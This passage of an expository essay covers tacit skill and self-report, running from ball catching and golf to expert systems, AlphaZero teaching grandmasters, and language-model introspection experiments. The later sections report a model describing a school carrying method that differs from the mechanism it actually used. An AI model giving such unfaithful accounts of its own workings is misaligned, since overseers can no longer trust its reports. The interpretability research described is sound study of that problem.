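| 0.25 | 0.92 m | 6.0 m | 8.7° |
| 0.50 | 1.23 m | 4.0 m | 17.0° |
| 0.75 | 0.92 m | 2.0 m | 24.7° |
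| 0.90 | 0.44 m | 0.8 m | 28.9° |

The ball starts to fall halfway through its flight, but the catcher has to keep looking higher because the ball is getting closer faster than it is dropping. If it is going to land in front of them, their gaze will eventually start to sink, and if it is going over their head, their gaze will rise faster and faster.

A catcher can use this without working out where the ball will land. If their gaze starts to sink, they run forward faster, and if its rise speeds up, they slow down or go back. As long as they keep their gaze rising at a decreasing rate, they and the ball will reach the same place at the same time. Reed and colleagues report that this theory accounts for 99 per cent of the variance in earlier measurements of people running to catch balls.

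In their first experiment, they asked 18 people who thought themselves above average at ball games how they would know where to go to catch a ball. Only one, a physics student who had tried to work out the answer on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and his theory of how to use it was wrong. The others either credited "experience" or said that they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight and ran forward if it was closer to the thrower than to them. They can't be using the highest point this way, because fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches it, and nothing in the catcher's view marks it.

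In the second experiment, Reed and colleagues explained what the angle of gaze was and asked 24 students how it would change for balls with different endings. The students did well on balls that fell short or went overhead. For a ball caught in front of the eyes, their accuracy was 28 per cent, and most thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were just as confident about this as about their correct answers, and the skilled players did no better than people who hardly ever played.

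The third experiment was designed with Shanks and St. John in mind. Nine students caught balls while attending to their gaze, and after each throw they chose one of seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. A camera recorded the actual angle of their gaze. For the throw that each student caught closest to eye level, only one student chose the right description, "up at a decreasing rate". Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the end.

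Nine people is a small group, and the six who chose "constant" were not far wrong, since the rise does slow down. The two who reported a drop are harder to discount, because they described the opposite of what had just happened to them. Better questions raised average accuracy for these catches from 28 per cent to 53 per cent across the experiments, as the sensitivity criterion would suggest. But insensitive questions could only explain why people said too little, not why they were confidently wrong.

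Reed and colleagues respond to the objection that catchers use some other cue, and know what it is, by arguing that any such cue would have to be so closely tied to the angle of gaze that people aware of it could easily work out what their gaze was doing. They also reply to Shanks and St. John's point about grammar, which is that if a speaker's rules exist only as the strengths of connections in a network, nobody would expect the speaker to report them, so the failure to do so proves little. Catchers may well hold their rule in that form too. In 2003 McLeod and Maass evolved a small artificial network that learned to run for balls, and it arrived at the same strategy after about 50 generations. But anyone can tell whether they are looking up or down, so people can normally report the information that the rule uses.

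### Reasons that did not move anyone

The people who said they watched for the top of the flight were probably imagining a throw seen from the side. They mistook a theory of catching for a memory of how they caught. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people routinely do this. They held that when we explain why we did something, we often have no access to the cause and supply a plausible one, much as an onlooker would.

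Their best-known evidence comes from a shop, where they asked 52 people to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers choosing each one rose from left to right, at 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have had an effect, almost everybody denied it.

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson expected too much of the shoppers, who had each made only one choice. The researchers could see the effect of position because they had compared many shoppers. Newell and Shanks add in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that position may not have been the immediate cause. Shoppers who work from left to right, and keep the latest pair unless it seems worse than the one before, will tend to end up with the pair on the right. They would be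 correct to deny that they chose it for its position. The last pair may even have looked finer to them, in which case its apparent quality did influence their choice, even though it was no finer than the others.

The study is still good evidence that people can overlook an influence on their choices and give reasons that could not justify those choices, but it is weaker evidence that they have no access to their own thinking. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report fairly accurately what they are attending to when they think aloud during a task. Asking them afterwards why they did it invites them to make something up. Thinking aloud would not have helped the ball catchers, who answered within seconds and were attending to the right thing.

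### What surgeons leave out

Experts leave out much of what they do even when they teach, although they then have good reason to give a full account. Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps they had compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the experts omitted 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions.

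The second figure is based on a list of only five decisions, of which each surgeon left out three or four. A teacher might also skip a step because it seems obvious, as someone giving directions does not mention opening the front door. In later interviews the same experts described 44 per cent of all the steps without help and 66 per cent after an interviewer had prompted them. They could therefore state much of what they had left out, though they needed a skilled questioner to do so. The list itself came from surgeons' accounts, so it could not include anything that none of them could report.

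### The pianist's fingers

Some people think that experts are better off not knowing how their skill works. Polanyi writes that a pianist who shifts attention to their fingers may have to stop playing, and *The mystery of expertise* gives the same warning about analysing a golf swing. Psychologists have mostly tested the idea on golfers, because a putt is easy to measure.

In *Knowledge, Knerves and Know-how* (1992), Rich Masters had beginners practise 400 putts. One group studied written coaching instructions. Another had to call out random letters while putting, which left them little chance to form rules about what they were doing. Masters then tested them with money at stake and a supposed expert judging them. The letter-calling group kept improving under this pressure, but the group with instructions did not. He called the problem *reinvestment*, in which anxious people start to control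 a movement using the rules they learned for it, and so disrupt it.

Another possible explanation is that the first group may have found the test easier because they no longer had to call out letters. When Hardy and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1996, some beginners had to keep calling out letters under pressure, and they still improved. But the letters also hurt performance, as the people who learned without instructions in Masters's experiment putted worse throughout.

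In *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001), Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr found that expert golfers could say more than novices about putting in general, but remembered less about the putt they had just made. Their memories improved when they used an oddly shaped putter, which forced them to pay attention. Beilock and Carr then trained beginners and put them under pressure. Those who had practised alone, or while listening for a word, got worse, but those who had practised in front of a video camera, and so were used to feeling self-conscious, did not. Pressure early in training helped, and became harmful only once the stroke was fairly automatic.

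A year later Beilock and colleagues asked footballers to dribble a ball while keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched it. Paying attention to this slowed experienced players when they used their better foot, but helped them when they used their weaker foot. It also helped novices.

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, thinks we can learn little about real experts from these experiments. In *Thought in Action* (2016) she argues that outstanding performers often think about what they are doing, and perform better as a result. She points out that footballers don't normally keep track of which side of the foot touched the ball, so the task may harm performance because it is irrelevant, not because it directs attention to the body. Laboratory players are often good amateurs with little reason to care how well they do. Dancers, by contrast, spend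 years attending to the line of an arm while they move it.

Beilock and Carr's video camera experiment partly supports Montero's view, since people who had practised putting while self-conscious could still putt when they felt that way later. Her other evidence comes mostly from experts' reports about themselves, and the catchers are a reason to treat such reports with care. A dancer who reports thinking during a performance is probably right, but is in a worse position to judge whether the thinking made the performance better.

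The broader evidence that attention to the body is harmful has weakened. Hundreds of experiments have compared people who focus on their own movements (the arms, in a golf swing) with people who focus on an effect (the club). In 2021 Chua and colleagues pooled this research and found that focusing on the effect was better for both immediate performance and learning. McKay and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, allowing for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The advantage fell from about 0.26 standard deviations to 0.01 for immediate performance, and from about 0.58 to 0.15 on later tests of learning. The results still varied widely between experiments, so attention to the body may matter in some situations, but nobody has shown reliably which ones. Most of these studies did not involve experts under pressure, so they do not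 refute Masters or Beilock and Carr, but they do remove the general rule that seemed to support those researchers' claims.

### Absorbed or thinking

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took cases where thinking about a skill harms performance as evidence about what expertise is. He held that beginners follow rules, while experts respond directly to the situation, without concepts or reasons. His example was Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who began to miss easy throws to first base. According to Dreyfus, Knoblauch could still make difficult throws, which left him no time to think.

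John McDowell, whom Dreyfus was criticising, replied in *What Myth?* (2007) that reflection may well have ruined Knoblauch's throws, but that this does not show that concepts are absent when skilled action goes well. Someone can act for a reason without stopping to consider it. If asked in his good years what he was doing, Knoblauch could have said that he was throwing the ball to first base to get the runner out.

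McDowell seems right about the throw as an intentional action, and Dreyfus seems right about the arm movement that carries it out. Knoblauch could state his aim and his reason for it, but that would not explain how he released the ball. Reed and colleagues make the same distinction about catching, where people are aware of the goal but not of how they control their running. Neither philosopher's view requires a player to be able to describe the movement, so experiments on attention cannot decide between them.

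### Necessary, useful or harmful?

Catching is the best evidence that a performer can have a skill without being able to report how it works. H.M., who improved at mirror drawing without remembering that he had practised, is further evidence. The letter-string and sugar-factory experiments are less decisive, because people could report more of what they had learned when researchers asked about the right things. In all these cases people knew what they were trying to do, and nothing here suggests that anyone could catch, putt or manage a factory without knowing that.

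Putting a skill into words is most useful early on and works best alongside practice. Berry and Broadbent found that people controlled the factory better when they received instruction and also talked aloud, but that neither helped on its own. Explicit learning also doesn't seem to prevent implicit learning. *The Relation Between Implicit and Explicit Learning* describes an experiment in which some people learned a sequence of movements explicitly and others implicitly. The researchers then hid the sequence among random movements, so that conscious knowledge would be hard to use, and concluded that the two kinds of knowledge had developed in parallel.

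Talking does not seem to do any harm when people solve problems in their heads. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did, though it slowed them down. People who had to explain their thinking did better than people who worked in silence.

The case for harm is strongest for practised movements, especially when a person under pressure consciously controls details that are normally automatic. Even then, the harm comes more from trying to follow a description than from the description itself. Reed and colleagues point out that a fielder who ran so as to make their gaze rise and then fall would never catch anything. Several of their subjects believed their gaze moved this way but still caught the ball.

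## Can a skill pass between people and machines without being stated?

A fielder who cannot say how they judge a catch cannot explain it to an engineer, and for a long time that seemed to rule out giving the skill to a machine. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later programmers mostly shared the assumption that a machine can do only what its builders can spell out.

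### Getting the rules out of experts

An *expert system* is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and applies them to new cases. Edward Shortliffe developed one of the first, MYCIN, at Stanford in the early 1970s. It used several hundred rules to advise doctors on antibiotics. One rule was, roughly, that a round bacterium that takes up Gram's stain and grows in chains is probably a streptococcus. In a test published in 1979, outside specialists rated treatment plans for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had written them. They rated MYCIN's at least as highly as those of Stanford's own experts.

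The hard part was getting the rules. Interviewers called knowledge engineers questioned specialists at length and turned the answers into rules. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, point out that this method depends on experts being able to put their reasoning into words. It also takes so much work that the results may be out of date before anyone uses them. An interviewer could miss a lot, given that the surgeons left out about half of their actions when they taught an operation.

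A correct rule may not be enough to teach from. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues mention that William Clancey raised this problem about the medical program MYCIN in 1983. One of his examples was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule leaves out the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. The program could avoid the mistake without knowing this, but a student who has learned only the rule cannot judge when an infection is dangerous enough to justify breaking it. The doctors had described enough for the program to act competently, but not enough to explain that competence.

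### Dreyfus's objection

Hubert Dreyfus, who held that experts act without rules, thought better interviews would not help. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he accused AI researchers of assuming that rules must produce any orderly behaviour, although the planets move in an orderly way without solving equations.

Dreyfus also argued that rules hold only if other things are equal. Drivers should stop at a red light, unless a police officer waves them through or an ambulance needs to get past. A programmer can add rules for these exceptions, but those rules will have exceptions too. In Dreyfus's view, experienced drivers already see what matters in the situation, so they do not work through a list of rules.

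In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that experts who have to state their rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use. They expected an expert system built from those rules to perform competently, but never as well as the experts.

This plausibly explains why the interviews were so difficult, though MYCIN's ratings fit the prediction poorly. The larger weakness is that Dreyfus drew a conclusion about machines from facts about people. That conclusion follows only if a machine has to work as people do or get its method from what they say.

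### Polanyi's paradox

The same problem seemed to explain which jobs computers had taken over. By 2012 computers, software and similar equipment made up more than 30 per cent of American business investment, compared with about 8 per cent in 1950, but they had replaced some kinds of work much more than others. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the MIT economist David Autor argued that programmers can automate a task if they can state its steps, as they can for much bookkeeping and repetitive factory work, but that people can't state the steps of everything they know how to do. He called this obstacle to automation *Polanyi's paradox*, after Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

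Abstract work that takes judgement, creativity or persuasion, such as a manager's, is hard to state in this way. So is manual work in changing surroundings, such as a cleaner's. The abstract work tends to be well paid and the manual work badly paid. Autor therefore used the paradox to explain the *polarisation* of the labour market, in which high-wage and low-wage jobs both grew while those in the middle declined.

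The paradox blocks automation only if someone has to state how *people* do the task. As the writer Nicholas Carr pointed out in the same year, a machine can get the same results without following the same rules. Its builders can give it a different method that they can state, or have it develop one that nobody states, and chess programmers have done both.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Its engineers, with help from grandmasters, had written a long formula for scoring positions, using factors such as loose pawns and the safety of the king. During play, the machine examined about 200 million positions a second and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. No grandmaster plays like this, though some of their knowledge went into the formula. Deep Blue did not need any knowledge they could not state, because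 it could search so much further than they could.

Lovelace's assumption still held for Deep Blue, whose method people had written down, but not for programs that learn from examples. Nobody can state a rule that picks out every handwritten 4, but anyone who can read can label thousands of pictures of digits. A training program then adjusts a network until its answers match the labels. The labels record the results of the skill but don't describe it, so the ability to read digits passes from people to the machine without anyone putting it into words.

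AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, did without examples from people as well. Its builders gave it the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero improved by playing against itself:

1. A search program follows the moves that the network rates as promising, looks several moves ahead, and uses the network's estimates to judge where each line leads.
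2. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone, and AlphaZero plays it.
3. When the game ends, the training program adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

After about nine hours of this, on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. It won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly 1/3,000 as many as Deep Blue had, so it depended much more on judging which positions were worth examining.

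No player had taught AlphaZero how to judge a position. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of the network's activations nevertheless corresponded closely to concepts that chess players use. Players and the network had apparently arrived at some of the same distinctions separately.

By late 2026 machines that learn in these ways could do a great deal of the abstract work on Autor's list. Language models had helped solve open problems in mathematics, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which mathematicians announced a counterexample in July 2026. Nobody had first written down how to have a mathematical idea. In results Cho and colleagues released in October, a language model's replies to children's arithmetic mistakes scored higher than expert tutors' replies. Language models are a less clear case than AlphaZero of learning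 skills that nobody has stated, though, because they learn from text that includes a vast number of textbooks, proofs and instructions, where people had already stated some of what the models can do.

### What builders still have to specify

AlphaZero's builders had to define winning, but they did not need to describe good chess. In Herbert Simon's terms, they supplied a test and a way of generating candidates. The builders of a system that recognises handwritten digits supply labelled pictures, and the builders of a language model supply text and the aim of predicting it.

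A machine can learn something from its examples that the people who chose them did not intend. The picture classifier that relied on a watermark had correctly learned from its examples that pictures with that mark showed horses. Dreyfus was more hopeful about networks than about rules, but he expected this kind of difficulty. He thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their sense of which things are alike.

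The test can be tacit too. When developers want a language model to give helpful answers, they often show people two answers and ask which is better. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the test when the language model is trained. The people choosing need to recognise the better answer, but they do not have to say what makes it better. Tasks remain difficult when there are few good examples and no one can reliably tell success from failure, such as giving advice whose effects will not appear for 30 years.

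### Michie's demand

Learning programs solved the builders' problem but made it harder for people to learn from the machine. An expert system could display its rules. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, thought that programs should be judged on how well people could learn from them as well as on their results, and in 1988 he proposed three standards. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as a set of rules. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches this to a person, who must then perform better than they would have by studying the data alone. AlphaZero on its own meets only the weak standard.

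The last requirement is useful because it "turns explanation into an empirical question" (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). Seeing what people can do with an explanation is enough, so nobody has to decide whether it looks clear.

Thirty years later, Muggleton and colleagues ran the first such test, with 43 cognitive science students in Osnabrück. The students saw facts about an imaginary chemistry, in which substances were connected by two kinds of link, and a few test results showing which pairs gave off heat. The chemistry was a relabelled family tree. The two links stood for "father of" and "mother of", and a pair gave off heat if one member was the other's grandparent. A program called Metagol had learned this pattern from the test results as four short rules, one for each combination of links (a father's father, a father's mother and so on).

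Only one of the 22 students who had to find the pattern themselves succeeded. The other 21 correctly answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions about new pairs, which rose to 5.24 after they read Metagol's rules. Their earlier practice explains little of this improvement, because the students who read the rules without trying to find them first averaged 4.33.

In this experiment, students gained the ability from the machine's description. But they had studied logic and could read the notation, and the rules were short. They may also have been working through the rules one at a time. Nobody tested whether they could still classify pairs a week later, or had come to see the pattern at a glance.

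In another experiment, with 78 students, Muggleton and colleagues found that a short rule can be hard to follow. Your ancestors can be defined briefly as your parents and your parents' ancestors, but this definition refers to itself, so a reader has to apply it repeatedly. Only 32 students recognised it as the definition of "ancestor", while 54 recognised "great-grandparent", whose definition takes up to eight separate rules.

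*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes Michie's *human window*, the range of descriptions that people can use because they demand neither too much memory nor too much calculation. In noughts and crosses, a table of the best move in each of the 5,000 or so positions would be perfect advice, but nobody could remember it. "Work out every possible continuation" is easy to remember, but takes too long. "Try to make two threats at once" falls within the window because it is easy enough to remember and apply.

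In experiments with simple two-player games, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that people given machine-learned rules within the window played better than people who taught themselves, while people given rules outside it played worse than the self-taught. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concluded that explanations written by language models, though fluent, were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning.

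### Teaching grandmasters without words

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that people did not have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters through examples alone. Michie, by contrast, assumed that a machine would have to state what it had learned before it could teach it.

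They defined a concept as a list of multipliers, v, that turns the network's activations into a single score. When AlphaZero chooses a move, its search has compared a preferred line of play with others that it rated lower. The researchers looked for a list that would score the preferred line higher at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations in the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the list for a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Many lists would satisfy this condition, so the method selects one as close to all zeros as possible. Suppose there are only three activations, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) in the rejected one. The list (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 0.9 and 0.3, which separates the two lines using only the second activation. If the same list separates good lines from bad ones in other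 positions, those positions are examples of the concept.

Most of the lists that this produced were of no use, because they worked for only one position or stood for something that players already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters:

- *Can another machine learn it?* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in a concept's example positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
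- *Is it new to people?* They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its list more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of what was left.

Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts.

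| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move next to the black king, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is then better if the pawn has moved, but lost if it is still on its old square. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

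Schut and colleagues tested only four players and call the result a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, which a control group could have tested. When they taught a machine, the researchers compared the concept's examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the machine learned more from the examples. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters. It is therefore fairly clear that the players came to choose AlphaZero's moves more often, but less clear that they learned the particular concepts.

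The grandmasters picked up some of AlphaZero's ability with hardly any description of it. They could give good reasons for individual moves, such as keeping a knight off an important square, but nobody, including the researchers, could say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common. The list of multipliers specifies each concept precisely, but only for someone who has AlphaZero's network and a computer. Chess players are used to learning from puzzles, and these four were among the best in the world at it, so weaker players might need a verbal explanation.

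### A machine as the interviewer

Cho and colleagues returned to the knowledge engineers' problem. They had a language model, GPT-4o, infer how experts work from what the experts did, rather than asking them.

The task was to reply to a child who had made an arithmetic mistake. In one conversation, a tutor asked how many cookies Mike had left if he started with four and ate three, and the child answered ten. A novice tutor called this a good try and awarded a point. An expert also praised the attempt, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

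GPT-4o received 320 such conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and wrote out the experts' method as a series of steps. A typical version has eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking questions that guide the child to the mistake, and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, Cho and colleagues used an account that an earlier team drew from interviews with four expert tutors. Its three steps are to identify the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and decide what the strategy is meant to achieve.

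They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave each person either one of these accounts or no guidance, and asked them to reply to five mistakes. The final sample was 456 people. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was. The table shows how far the novices fell short of experts replying to the same mistakes.

| Guidance | Average shortfall, in points |
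|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices given the last kind of guidance scored about as well as the experts. Both the conversations and the freedom to write more steps seem to have mattered. When GPT-4o had to use three steps, its account helped no more than the experts' own, so some of the experts' disadvantage may come from the format of their account rather than from what they couldn't say.

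Nearly all of the advantage over the experts' account was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was too small to be statistically reliable. About 60 per cent of the replies written with GPT-4o's eight steps opened with something like "Good try", which is easy to do once someone suggests it. But in the conversation about the cookies, the novice had praised the child too, and the expert's reply was better because of the drawing.

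The scores also need some caution. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (correlation 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). In a companion test where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, its unguided replies scored almost the same as the experts'. Either the model was already as good as an expert tutor, or the scale misses part of what makes the experts good. No child read the new replies, so nobody knows which would have helped a child learn. The study also covers only one subject and a single short session. An older, weaker model produced accounts that did not help.

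The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that language models can explain experts better than the experts can. The novices' scores show that the eight steps are good advice, by this measure, but not that the experts follow them. In Quine's terms, the steps may fit the experts' replies without guiding them, just as a good coach's advice need not describe what the coach does. The description that improved the novices' writing may therefore not describe the experts' knowledge. A better test would give the same experts new mistakes to reply to and check whether GPT-4o's account predicts their replies, including when they would use a drawing, more accurately than their own account does.

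## Can language models say how they do what they do?

GPT-4o's eight steps may be good advice without describing what expert tutors do. Similarly, a language model can describe a sound method that it didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it described the method children learn at school, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But the researchers found that it had reached 95 in another way.

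### Two paths to 95

The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9. The model had in effect memorised that numbers ending in these digits add up to something ending in 5. Together the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

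The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. As long as the estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest number ending in 5 is the correct answer.

The model's explanation was partly right, since the model did use the last digits, 6 and 9. But the researchers found nothing in the model that carried a 1 or added the tens, and the explanation left out the estimate. In Quine's terms, the school method fits the model's answer but did not guide it.

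### How the researchers traced the paths

A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a *replacement model*, which approximately reproduces the original model's activations using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them each respond to one recognisable thing.

Researchers find out what a feature responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it. For addition, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid. A feature for totals near 92 would appear as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 would appear as evenly spaced dots.

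They then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the active features affected one another and the answer on a single input. They removed the features and connections that made little difference and grouped the features that did similar jobs. For 36 + 59, the two paths remained. They also drew a graph for the conversation in which they had asked for an explanation, and found that the same features had produced the answer 95.

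Because a graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Their published test of the "6 plus 9" feature uses a different task, in which the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature helps produce the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

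This is good evidence about what the feature does, but not a direct test of 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and that even those graphs capture a small fraction of what happens in the model. The method also treats the way the model moves information from one word to another as given, so it cannot rule out that an undetected mechanism also carried a 1. But the paths it found are enough to produce the answer, and the model's explanation omits one of them.

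### Learning to add and learning to explain

A language model learns both to add and to explain addition by predicting text. It can predict the answers to sums using any mechanism that produces the right digits. But people explain sums by describing how to carry the 1, so the model learns to predict that explanation whatever mechanism it uses. This training never compares the explanation with the mechanism, so it doesn't correct the model when the two differ.

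A language model's reports might draw on what happens inside it. Philosophers say people have *privileged access* to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains this with the example of hunger. You can tell you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you do or say.

An accurate self-report is not enough to show that a language model has access to its own workings. Models have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how randomly they choose each next word, and a model can sometimes report its own temperature correctly. But its report follows the style of the text it has just written, which anyone can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models estimate their own temperature no better than they estimate other models'.

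### Predicting oneself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared how well a model predicts its own answers with how well another model predicts them from the same information. The models had to predict features of an answer, such as its second letter or whether a number would be even. The researchers trained both Llama 70B and GPT-4o on examples of Llama's behaviour, then tested them on new sets of questions. They repeated the experiment with the two models' roles swapped.

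| Model making the prediction | Correct about Llama 70B | Correct about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, even though GPT-4o was more capable. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour hardly improved its predictions of Llama. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 22 per cent, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

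Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount" may work out "Fuji" internally and then pick out the "u". To do this, it needs access to its answer but not to how it arrived at that answer.

Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict features of their longer answers. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they would have to compose the story first. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give up an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly in 74.5 per cent of these cases, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly in 76.5 per cent.

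*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another negative result, from an experiment by Song and colleagues. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. A model's answers about grammar may therefore not come from whatever guides the sentences it writes.

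### Preferences that nobody stated

Researchers can check a model's report of *how* it decides only if they know how it decides. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained known preferences into GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They invented 100 characters who each faced one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing a flat to buy. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. An option's score was the sum of its attribute values, each multiplied by its weight, and the character always chose the option with the higher score.

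Suppose Macbeth's numbers include 60 for high ceilings and −40 for floor area. Counting only these two, a flat that scores 0.8 for ceilings and 0.3 for area gets 48 − 12 = 36. A larger flat with lower ceilings, scoring 0.5 for ceilings and 0.9 for area, gets 30 − 36 = −6, so he chooses the first flat. The models were given 50 choices by each character but not the numbers.

The researchers worked out from the models' later choices how much weight they gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The reported weights correlated with the measured ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Versions without the training gave answers almost unrelated to the measured weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats cannot explain the result. Training the models on correct reports about half of the characters raised the correlation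 for the other half to about 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences the models already had.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in how much each feature mattered, so they are informative but imprecise. Plunkett and colleagues also accept that the models may not have introspected. Training a model to choose high ceilings may also train it, through a separate mechanism, to say that high ceilings matter. This could also explain why models that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking.

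*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing such cases by checking whether the report and the decision share an internal computation. This resembles Davies's search for a causal common factor, since altering a shared mechanism should change both the decision and the report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses interventions in training too, so that a model's reports depend more on the internal signal itself and less on something that merely correlates with it.

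### Planting a thought

Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the addition study, used interventions to test whether models notice changes in their own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the method, which other researchers were already discussing in 2025:

1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations.
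2. Subtract its average activations for other words. What remains roughly represents bread.
3. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one.
4. On some trials, add the bread pattern to its activations while it answers.

To succeed, the model had to report a thought before mentioning the word, and then name the thought correctly. If it mentioned the word first, it might have noticed the thought only by reading its own output.

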